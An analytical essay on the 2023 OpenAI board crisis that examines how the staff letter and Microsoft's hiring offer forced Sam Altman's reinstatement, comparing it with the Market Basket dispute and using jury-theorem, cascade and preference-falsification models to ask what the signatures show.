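The "twitch guy" was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, had reportedly turned the board down. In a statement that night, the directors called Altman's removal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement was firmer than Friday's announcement but hardly more specific. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on it.

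Replacing Murati was understandable, since she was working to bring Altman back. But the directors had publicly called her "exceptionally qualified" on Friday, and by replacing her with an outsider, Shear, on Sunday, they lost their last claim to continuity. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning. Shear had no following inside OpenAI, so the board now depended on a staff that neither he nor the directors knew well.

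### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Late on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* page timestamps its first report at 12:17am Pacific on Monday. Microsoft also promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. Employees who threatened to quit could now name a place where they would keep their colleagues and their old boss, rather than scatter. Fortune (2023) judged that Nadella had "shrewdly forced the board's hand".

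The Information had the staff letter by 6:49am. Altman had already texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, so some version of it existed earlier. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Altman therefore knew about the letter in advance and had, or at least sought, a say in its timing. The letter was part of his negotiation as well as a protest by his staff, though they may still have signed it sincerely.

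The signatories addressed the directors as "you" and accused them mainly of incompetence. They wrote that the way the board had fired Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes most of the details. According to the letter, the executives had asked many times for specific facts, but the directors had "never provided any written evidence". The executives had also suggested that the board resign in favour of a qualified one, and had worked with it "around the clock" to find an agreement. The board had then replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". The signatories also quoted the remark about the mission, but attributed it to the whole board without naming Toner.

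Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* gives the closing demands. The signatories wanted:

- every current director to resign
- two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd"
- Altman and Brockman to return.

Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. The signatories first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then, more firmly, that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They asked for nothing that would outlast the crisis, such as a board seat for employees or a right to hear the directors' reasons next time.

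Murati signed first. Sun Journal lists Lightcap, Kwon and the head of safety, Lilian Weng, among the other senior signatories, along with many of the top researchers. Employees who opened the letter therefore saw that much of the management had already signed. Like the other signatories, Murati complained that the board had produced no written evidence, although she had supplied most of the written evidence it had. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo too, but he did not definitely remember doing so.

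News reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing throughout Monday. Roughly two-thirds of the company had signed before most Californians were at work. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures, besides those of Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (about 97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other reported figures, such as 670, 738 and 745, fit this rise. Field's "more than 750" covers the days that followed.

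### Sutskever signs, and the directors hold out

Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed the letter. On Monday morning he wrote on social media that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change his position. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity. The letter called for all current directors to resign, including him, but he did not say that he would.

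Sutskever's change of heart did not give Altman's side control of the board. The other three directors still opposed Altman, and his side needed two of them. If the 2016 voting rules still applied, those three could have removed Sutskever. But Sutskever had written the case against Altman and was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, so once he apologised for the firing, the others had nobody inside the company who would argue for it. Murati understood this at once and texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to having the board resign. "For real this time?" he asked. "It seems so," she wrote. "Ilya signed our petition."

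The Irish Times reported that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Venture investors were looking for legal ways to force a reversal, and one person at a fund said that a lawsuit could come the next day, without saying what kind. This was probably the investors' weakest threat, because they had few legal rights over the nonprofit. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

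Rival companies added to the damage by trying to hire OpenAI's staff, without taking a side in the dispute. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV. Mustafa Suleyman invited staff to join his startup, Inflection. Some of OpenAI's customers began to ask Anthropic and the AI company Cohere about alternatives. The risk of losing staff and customers worried Altman's supporters as well as the board. Murati asked Nadella to make a public statement in support of the team because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. A threat to move to Microsoft together would be much weaker if people started leaving separately for other companies.

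Shear tried to find a compromise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that he promised to hire an independent investigator. In a post that Fortune (2023) quoted, he also denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement on safety, and wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. He presumably meant to calm the staff. But he had also told people who might have backed the board over safety that safety was not the issue, and an investigator's report would have come weeks too late.

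Nadella said in interviews that he would support Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. Nadella could accept either outcome, but if the directors held out, they risked keeping legal control of a company whose staff and leadership had moved to Microsoft, its largest investor. That would have been a poor result for a board worried about oversight. Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that "intense discussions" would resume in the morning.

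### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman's return became official the next day. The new board initially had three members: Taylor as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into his conduct and the events around his removal.

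| Who | What they gained | What they gave up or failed to get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman and Brockman | Their jobs; the departure of three directors who had voted against Altman | Their board seats, at first; the immediate exoneration that Altman wanted |
| The four directors | An inquiry; a seat for D'Angelo; a board without Altman | The dismissal itself; the other three seats |
| Staff | The return of both men; Taylor as a director | The removal of D'Angelo; a seat for Hurd |
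| Microsoft | A partner that was still intact; a board observer | A vote on the board |

The staff's letter had demanded that all the directors go, but D'Angelo, who had signed the dismissal, kept his seat. The settlement also kept the independent investigation proposed by Shear, who was chief executive for about two days. D'Angelo's place on the new board meant that one member knew why the departing directors had acted and could make sure the investigation went ahead. The investigation was the most useful thing those directors got from the settlement, because it would let somebody examine their reasons without a deadline or a threatened walkout.

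They had less success with the board's make-up. Taylor had been on the investors' list and named in the staff letter, and Fortune described both him and Summers as more "investor-friendly" than the people they replaced. The new members had their seats because the campaign to bring Altman back had worked, though they did not formally owe them to him. In a message OpenAI published at the end of the month, Altman thanked Taylor, Summers, Hurd and Chesky for putting their lives on hold, and wrote that the company had not lost a single customer.

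Taylor (2023) posted that he intended to step away once the transitional tasks were complete and leave oversight of OpenAI to his colleagues. He was still chairman in March 2024, when he announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

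## Why the threat to leave worked

On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI's directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out. A day later they agreed to take him back, although no court or shareholder had forced them to. The staff had threatened in a letter to leave, so the directors could expect to lose many of them if they kept him out.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this kind of pressure. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put off leaving and try voice first. Managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave, so voice usually works better when exit is possible. In the letter, the signatories used voice and threatened exit if the board ignored them. But their loyalty was mostly to Altman and each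 other, so the board got little benefit from it.

Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. OpenAI had already lost some of Altman's sharpest critics when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. If they had stayed, the board might have had some allies on the staff in 2023.

### The board's choice

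A board can stick to an unpopular decision only if the organization that remains can still serve its purpose. OpenAI's directors had hoped for an intact company under a new chief executive. Once staff threatened in their letter to leave, the directors had to compare the company under Altman with one that might keep only a fraction of its staff.

Let K be the value of the intact company under a new chief executive, judged by the board's own purpose. Let A be the value of the outcome in which Altman returns, and R the value of the outcome in which most of the staff leave. If the probability that they really leave is p, holding out is worth (1 − p)K + pR on average. The board does better by giving in when

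p > (K − A) / (K − R)

A threat to leave can work even if the board thinks the staff are probably bluffing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the directors score keeping Altman out with the staff intact at 100, his return at 60 and a mass departure at 10. They should give in once they think the chance of a mass departure is above 44%. If they score his return at 80, the threshold falls to 22%.

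Directors who think Altman's return would be worse than losing the staff should not give in, however likely the staff are to leave. Toner came close to this position when she said that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This position makes most sense if the staff would scatter and Altman would have to start again with nothing.

Microsoft's offer meant that if the staff followed Altman there, he would be running much the same team with Microsoft's money, and no nonprofit board could dismiss him. The offer was therefore most persuasive to directors who distrusted Altman and thought he needed close supervision, because if he returned to OpenAI he would be under new directors and an investigation.

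Beltran (2023) reported that venture firms were fighting for Altman's return because OpenAI might become worthless if he went to Microsoft. Yaron Nili, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, said in a Bloomberg Law article that software needs specialised employees to keep improving it, and he called it "mission crucial" for a board not to damage that workforce. OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 for a while with a small staff, but it would have struggled to build a successor.

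### What the staff needed before they could leave

California law favored the staff. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code bans non-compete contracts, with only narrow exceptions, such as for the sale of a business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for restraints that were merely limited in scope. OpenAI therefore could not have stopped a researcher from joining Microsoft the next morning. An English court could have enforced a reasonable non-compete clause, and the letter would have been much less frightening if staff had needed to wait a few months before joining Microsoft. California does protect trade secrets, so the researchers could have taken their skills but not OpenAI's code, data or models.

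The staff also had to act together. A researcher who leaves alone gives up her colleagues and perhaps some of her equity, and the company carries on without her. If 700 people leave, anyone who stays has equity in an almost empty company. So each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. The letter changed those expectations by showing how many others had signed, including the executives who would organise a move. Executives can also negotiate for the whole group, which a few hundred separate job applicants cannot do.

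The employees also needed somewhere to go. The letter, as theSkimm quoted it, cited Microsoft's assurance of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Other companies wanted the researchers, but an offer to hire twenty of them would not have helped a group of 700 who wanted to stay together.

A new employer also needed enough computing power to train large models. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, estimated on the Monday that starting a new company would have set Altman's group back more than a year. They thought the group might lose almost no time at Microsoft if it could use OpenAI's training data and code, and perhaps four to six months if it could not. They wrote that Microsoft already had legal rights to GPT-4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and was buying more than 400,000 AI chips for the following year. These were quick estimates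 by two outside industry analysts, and Microsoft had not confirmed them.

Microsoft could also make staying less attractive. Patel and Nishball thought Microsoft could probably withhold some of the computing capacity it had planned to supply to OpenAI and give it to the new team. In the board's choice, only Microsoft could both raise p, by giving the staff a good alternative, and lower R, by withholding computing capacity from whatever they left behind.

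According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, people familiar with Microsoft's thinking said that its main goal was to keep its access to the best AI technology, and that it might ask for a larger role on OpenAI's board. Microsoft probably preferred keeping that access through an intact OpenAI to hiring and paying 700 people, so its offer to hire OpenAI's staff may have been worth most to it if nobody accepted.

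### The money

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's staff were weeks away from a chance to sell equity at a valuation of about $86 billion. Thrive Capital was leading the tender offer, which The Information described as in its final stages. It was due to end in early December, and according to Fortune (2023) no money had yet changed hands.

Most employees held profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. Patel and Nishball estimated that key employees' units would have been worth more than $10 million per person. The tender would have let holders turn only part of that value into cash. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each. The real distribution must have been very uneven,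 and former employees and other investors could sell too.

The prospects for the sale rose and fell with Altman's chances of returning. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. By that night, his return looked likely and the sale seemed safe again. After the board chose Shear, Fortune called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. It was back on within hours of his reinstatement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in February that OpenAI had completed the sale after a delay.

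The tender offer, which was about to close, gave staff a reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out their threat, because moving to Microsoft would have killed the sale too. The threat was only credible if Microsoft would make up the loss. Patel and Nishball expected it to offer long-serving staff packages of more than $10 million, paid in Microsoft stock over several years. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of a Business Insider report, says that Microsoft had agreed verbally to match their pay but seemed unlikely to do so, particularly for equity.

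It emerged at the Musk trial in spring 2026 that Brockman's stake was worth close to $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. OpenAI's valuation had risen many times over since November 2023, when nobody could have counted on stakes worth that much. Brockman already had a great deal to lose in 2023, yet he resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered him anything. He may have resigned partly to get Altman back, but that was a risky way to protect his stake.

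### Would they really have gone?

Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft did not want to work there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) cites Business Insider's finding that current and former employees were averse to joining Microsoft. They thought it was slow and bureaucratic, and they expected to lose money. Sohail's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* covers the same report, in which a former employee called the threat a bluff and others said they had felt pressure to sign the letter.

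This is good evidence that staff preferred OpenAI under Altman to Microsoft under Altman, which nobody doubted. It is weaker evidence of what they would have chosen if the board had not reinstated Altman. They would then have had to choose between Microsoft and an OpenAI run by Shear, with no tender offer, fewer colleagues and perhaps less computing power. Someone who strongly disliked Microsoft could still have preferred it to that. What staff said in December, when Altman was back and the tender offer was likely to go ahead, is also not a reliable guide to what they would have done in November.

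Some staff would certainly have left, since dozens had announced their resignations before most of the signatures came in. It is much harder to guess how many would have gone to Microsoft. With a few more days to think, people would have compared offers from Anthropic, Google and others, and some would have waited to see what Shear did. The board would then have faced a badly weakened OpenAI, with staff spread across the industry rather than all at Microsoft. Directors who mainly feared Altman running a frontier lab without oversight might have found this tolerable. If the threat to go to Microsoft was largely a bluff, those directors had more reason to hold out than they realized.

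But the directors could not safely wait to see whether employees were bluffing. If the team left, they could not expect an apology a week later to bring it back. They had no reliable way to ask employees privately what they would do, and the executives who might have told them had signed the letter.

### Market Basket, where the second removal held

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, is the closest thing to a repeated test of whether a staff revolt can reinstate a chief executive. In 2014 a revolt helped its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, get his job back. In 2025 a different board removed him again, and he did not return.

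Most of the facts come from *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a decision by the Delaware judge Laster (2026). In June 2014 one family member switched sides and gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares. They took control of the board, which fired Demoulas for failing to provide information and refusing to meet directors. Most employees stopped work, many suppliers refused orders, customers stayed away, and eventually all the stores closed. Fortune's *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (2014) reports that the company had 71 stores and 25,000 employees, and that the standoff lasted six weeks. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. Demoulas returned because he and his three sisters then bought out the cousins for $1.6 billion, not because the board changed its mind.

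These workers had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. They did not threaten to join a competitor, and a rival would not have hired 25,000 of them. Their protest better fits Hirschman's account of the boycott, in which people withdraw for a time and intend to come back once they get what they want. It worked because a supermarket loses money every day it has no staff or customers. If staff stop work for longer than an AI company can afford, its board can also lose, even when no other employer is ready to hire them.

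Demoulas told the court that he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster did not believe him, and found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

By 2025 his sisters, who together held about 61% of the shares, had put three outside directors on the board. These directors spent years trying to work with him. In August 2024 they gave him a written list of demands, such as a budget, a succession plan and access to other managers. He ignored most of it. After the directors heard from two people that his lieutenants were telling employees to be ready to choose sides, they hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded the director they thought would warn him.

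In late May 2025 the board suspended Demoulas, his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law, all with pay, while a law firm investigated. Two of the lieutenants ignored the ban and visited more than 25 company sites to rally support. But eight weeks after the suspension, GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025) found shoppers still unsure whether anyone wanted them to boycott. Even two executives the company had fired said boycotting was a personal choice. The board dismissed Demoulas in September and made the finance chief of 26 years interim chief executive. Laster upheld the decision in April 2026 and noted that the company was performing well. Demoulas has decided not to appeal.

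| | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 | OpenAI, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning to the chief executive | The board had complained about missing information | Written list of demands, nine months before the suspension | None that the dismissal was coming |
| His allies in management | Free to organise | Suspended with him | Still running the company |
| Owners and funders | Family split, with a narrow majority for the board | Majority owners behind the board | Investors behind Altman |
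| Replacement | Overwhelmed by the walkout | A group of executives, then the finance chief | Murati, who wanted Altman back, then Shear |
| Result | Owners sold to Demoulas and his sisters | Removal held | Altman back within five days |

Several things differed between 2014 and 2025, so nobody can say which decided the outcome in 2025. The suspensions probably mattered a good deal, because they removed the people most able to coordinate a walkout before one began. The owners mattered too, since in 2014 a buyer from within the family was ready to end the fight, while in 2025 the majority did not want to sell. Employees may also have felt they had less to lose, because the board kept promising that the company was not for sale. In its statement after the ruling, quoted in CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* (2026), the board also committed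 to low prices and profit sharing.

OpenAI's directors could have copied some of what Market Basket's directors did, such as writing a list of demands and suspending the chief executive. But they could not have suspended Murati, Kwon, Lightcap and the leading researchers and kept the company running. OpenAI also had no majority owners to back them. Market Basket's directors risked a walkout too, but most of the people leaving would have wanted their old jobs back, which is less frightening than losing a research team for good.

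The ruling suggests that the OpenAI board's secrecy was not a legal problem. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) explains that Delaware directors need not give a chief executive enough warning to block his removal, as long as they do not actively deceive him. The case concerned a business owned by shareholders, though, and a judge who approves a dismissal cannot stop employees from leaving over it.

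### Groups that did leave

Microsoft soon showed that it could absorb most of an AI lab. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three co-founders of Inflection, along with most of the startup's roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models, and investors got their money back with a modest gain.

Like Nadella's offer to OpenAI's staff, the deal included jobs, computing power and rights to the technology. But Inflection agreed to it, its investors were paid, and the group was about a tenth of the size. The deal makes Microsoft's 2023 offer look more believable, but it does not prove that Microsoft could have taken in 700 people at once. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses, but the founders' departure ended its attempt to compete at the frontier.

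Murati had the opposite experience at Thinking Machines Lab, the startup she founded after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026 her co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another founding team member. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). At least two more researchers were reported to be leaving the next day. Murati reportedly told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct" (Kahn and Goldman, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, 2026). Simo told OpenAI's staff she did not share those concerns.

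A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The reporters also cite the larger companies' computing power and frustration about what Thinking Machines was going to build. The people who left apparently made no public demand of Murati, so she could not have kept them by changing a decision, though she might have by paying them more.

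The group soon split up. Metz moved to Meta in August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Zoph left for Google DeepMind days later, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). Lilian Weng, who had signed the 2023 letter, stepped down from Thinking Machines in July because of stress and illness and rejoined OpenAI within days, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). If a few close colleagues could not stay together for a year, OpenAI's 700 signatories might not have stayed together for long at Microsoft either.

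Investors remained interested in Thinking Machines. They had valued it at about $12 billion in 2025, and by September 2026 it was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that by November a third of the team had left and the company was preparing to raise $5 billion. A young company with a founder investors trust can apparently survive losing a third of its staff over many months. OpenAI's directors had to consider losing nearly all of their staff within days, along with the founder investors trusted.

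## When the collective judgement of staff is mistaken

A threat to leave can defeat a board whether or not the people making it are right, but OpenAI's leaders have kept citing the staff letter to answer Altman's critics. When Toner said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had lied to the board, Bret Taylor replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and the old board's resignation, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. OpenAI's lawyers also cited the letter during the Musk trial, The Standard reported, although Altman's honesty was a central issue there.

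An outsider can learn from the agreement of more than 700 employees only if they would have acted differently had the facts been different. If nearly all of them would have signed whether or not Altman was honest, their signatures are not evidence of his honesty, however unlikely it seems that so many people could be wrong about their own workplace.

### One signature for three questions

Employees who read the letter had at least three things to decide: whether Altman had been candid with the board, whether the directors were competent, and whether OpenAI should survive as the company they knew. They could give only one answer to all three, by signing or not signing. The signatories complained that the directors had given no evidence for their accusation but did not vouch for Altman's honesty.

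Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, though both doubted Altman's candour. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). When lawyers asked Murati whether by autumn 2023 she had thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." They probably knew more of the case against Altman than anyone else who signed.

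Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that worked on controlling future AI systems, refused to sign the employees' letter. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign, because employees no longer trusted them, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. The signatories did ask for two "lead independent directors", but they suggested the names themselves and made no requests about the rest of the board. Judging by signatures alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that Murati sided with Altman and Aschenbrenner with the directors.

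Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offers another reading, that the vast majority of employees preferred to work at a more traditional startup. If so, the letter was largely a vote about what kind of company OpenAI should be. Staff know best what they prefer, but OpenAI had a nonprofit board partly so that somebody could overrule those preferences when they conflicted with the mission.

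### What the jury theorem requires

The classic argument for trusting a large group is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group chooses independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and each has the same probability p of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half, and 0 if p is below one half.

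If 745 people (one of the reported totals for the letter) are each right 55% of the time, about 410 of them will be right on average. Chance rarely brings that number below the 373 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 99.7% of the time. If each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 0.3% of the time, so a slight bias that everyone shares is enough to make a large group almost always wrong.

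Employees probably had a much better than even chance of judging the board's competence correctly, because they had watched the directors replace the chief executive twice in three days without explaining why.

Staff were much worse placed to judge Altman's candour. Murati complained that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, which nobody can detect from their own conversations with him. According to The Standard, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had always dealt honestly with him. Hundreds of employees could truthfully have said the same even if Murati was right. Since Altman's allies spoke up while the directors stayed silent, the typical employee may well have been more likely to be wrong than right on this question.

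The size of the majority is also evidence of why staff signed. If 770 people decide independently and each has a 55% chance of signing, about 424 will sign, and a total above 500 will practically never occur. So when 97% of staff sign, either the right answer was obvious to nearly everybody or something pushed them in the same direction. It may have been obvious that the directors had mishandled the dismissal, but it cannot have been obvious whether Altman had been candid, because hardly anyone had seen the evidence.

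### Judgements with a common source

Condorcet's theorem depends heavily on independence. Statisticians measure the dependence between two people's judgements by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. When every pair in a group of n people has the same correlation, the group's average judgement is about as informative as that of a smaller number of independent people:

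effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 745 people and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 745 / 75.4, or about ten independent judges. Ten such judges who are each right 55% of the time, and who break ties with a coin toss, reach the right answer only about 62% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the formula concerns averages rather than majority votes. Adding more people hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.1 a hundred people are already equivalent to about nine independent judges, and no crowd can be equivalent to more than ten.

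Nobody measured the correlation at OpenAI, and 0.1 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think it was not small. The directors had published a single sentence of explanation. Most of what staff heard after that came from executives who wanted Altman back, or from Altman and Brockman, who were reportedly phoning employees about an "evil coup". Altman told the New Yorker, in an article Mowshowitz quotes, that he had spent over twelve hours a day on the phone. Some staff stayed up all night debating what to do, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Such a debate can correct mistakes if somebody in the room knows something the others don't, but the people who knew most about the directors' reasons were keeping quiet.

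Toner said in her interview that people inside the company heard early on that either Altman would come back at once, with a board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither of these. Hundreds of people who start from the same false choice can each reason carefully and still make the same mistake.

### How a few early signatures can decide the rest

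Even people with separate sources of information can stop adding to what the group knows once they watch each other. Economists call this an information cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the best-known model of it in 1992.

Suppose employees decide one after another whether to back a letter. Each has a private hint about the right answer that is correct 55% of the time, and can see all earlier decisions. If the first two people sign, the third should sign even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her signature and should sign as well. The same happens whenever one side gets two ahead. In this version of the model, where people follow their own hint if the evidence is balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer about 40% of the time, and adding a thousand more people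 doesn't improve that figure.

OpenAI's staff could see that senior managers had already signed and that the total was rising. By 11:45am, Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* had raised its count from over 500 names to more than 650. An employee who had joined in September and never met a director could sensibly have concluded that Murati and 500 colleagues knew something she did not.

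The cascade model leaves out conversation. Employees in the model see only what others did, while OpenAI's employees could ask each other why they signed. A cascade therefore most plausibly explains the signatures of people who signed later or knew little about the dispute, and it poorly explains the actions of those who organised the letter. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on only a few people's private information. One piece of credible public evidence can make later people change their minds, but OpenAI's directors never published any.

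### Signing against one's own view

In a cascade, people sign because they have come to believe the letter is right. People may also sign a letter they believe is wrong. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure.

Suppose an employee thinks that one more name won't affect whether the letter succeeds. Let B be the net value she sees in signing, apart from any punishment, so that B is negative if she supports the board. Let q be the chance that the letter succeeds. If it does, people who did not sign pay a penalty r, such as a stalled career under a chief executive who knows they did not back him. If it fails, people who signed pay a penalty c. She signs if

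B + q·r > (1 − q)·c

which is the same as q > (c − B) / (r + c). With B = −2 and both penalties at 5, she signs once q exceeds 0.7. She does not need to change her mind about the board, only to conclude that the board will probably lose.

Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made it less risky to sign a letter that might fail. If the offer cut c from 5 to 1, the same employee would sign once q exceeded 0.5. The offer could therefore have led people to sign even if they would never have gone to Microsoft.

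Now imagine a whole company, with both penalties back at 5:

| Share of staff | View of the letter | B | Signs once q exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | Support it | 3 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Indifferent | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | Mildly support the board | −2 | 0.7 |
| 5% | Strongly support the board | −6 | Never |

Suppose that everyone starts by giving the letter a 30% chance of success, then estimates its chance as the share of staff who have signed. The supporters sign first, which raises the estimate to 55%. The indifferent sign next, raising it to 75%, and then the board's mild supporters sign too. In the end, 95% of the staff have signed the letter, although only 55% wanted to.

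These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the supporters had initially given the letter a 10% chance of succeeding, nobody would have signed, and an outsider might have concluded that the staff were content with the board. Fear of punishment can hide support for a chief executive as well as opposition to him.

### What signatories have said about their reasons

Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who testified for Musk's side about the release in India, also told the jury that she had signed the demand for the old directors' resignation only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report from May 2026, quotes her as saying that his return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". After he returned, she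 worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Campbell was speaking two and a half years later, after leaving a company that had closed her team. A safety researcher also has an obvious reason to explain away such a signature. But she said under questioning that Musk's AI company probably had an inferior approach to safety, which did not help the side that had called her.

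Her reasoning made sense given what her colleagues were doing, but each new signature made a collapse without Altman more likely, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign. In the model, B rose as the list grew. An employee who shared the directors' doubts about Altman could sign for this reason without being afraid of anyone.

Staff also had a financial reason to avoid a collapse, since they were weeks away from a chance to sell equity. According to Sohail, one employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Sohail's summary of Business Insider's reporting puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. Employees with that much to lose have good reason to think hard about who can run the business. They have much less reason to find out whether Altman misled the board, and some reason to avoid finding out.

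Toner's explanation was that people were scared to go against Altman because they had experienced him retaliating against critics. She said that those who had had terrible experiences with him could not say so in case he stayed in power. Toner was defending her own decision and named nobody, but some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pushed to sign, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had too. He named Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike as the most senior people who had not signed. By the time he spoke, both had left and OpenAI had fired him. He said that a lawyer who questioned him before the firing had asked what he was up to during the board crisis. OpenAI told staff that it had fired him for leaking information.

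Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, finds it telling that a large portion of the people who did not sign the letter had left within about six months. But people who disagree with a company's leaders are more likely to leave anyway, so they could have left without anyone punishing them. Their leaving in 2024 is also uncertain evidence of what their colleagues expected in November 2023, and only that expectation could have affected who signed.

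Fear of Altman probably does not explain most of the 747 signatures. Few junior engineers had clashed with him, and many employees admired him. Fear may have done more damage by silencing a handful of executives and researchers who had seen the behaviour the directors complained of. Their colleagues would have learned far more from hearing one of them speak than from another hundred signatures.

### The case for the staff, and against

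The staff's defenders can point out that employees saw Altman raise money, recruit people and set priorities, while the outside directors saw him mostly at meetings. Anna Makanju, the executive who kept staff informed during the crisis, said at Davos in January 2024 that employees had pressed for his return because they believed it was the "right thing" (Fortune, 2024). She worked for Altman, but many signatories would surely have agreed with her.

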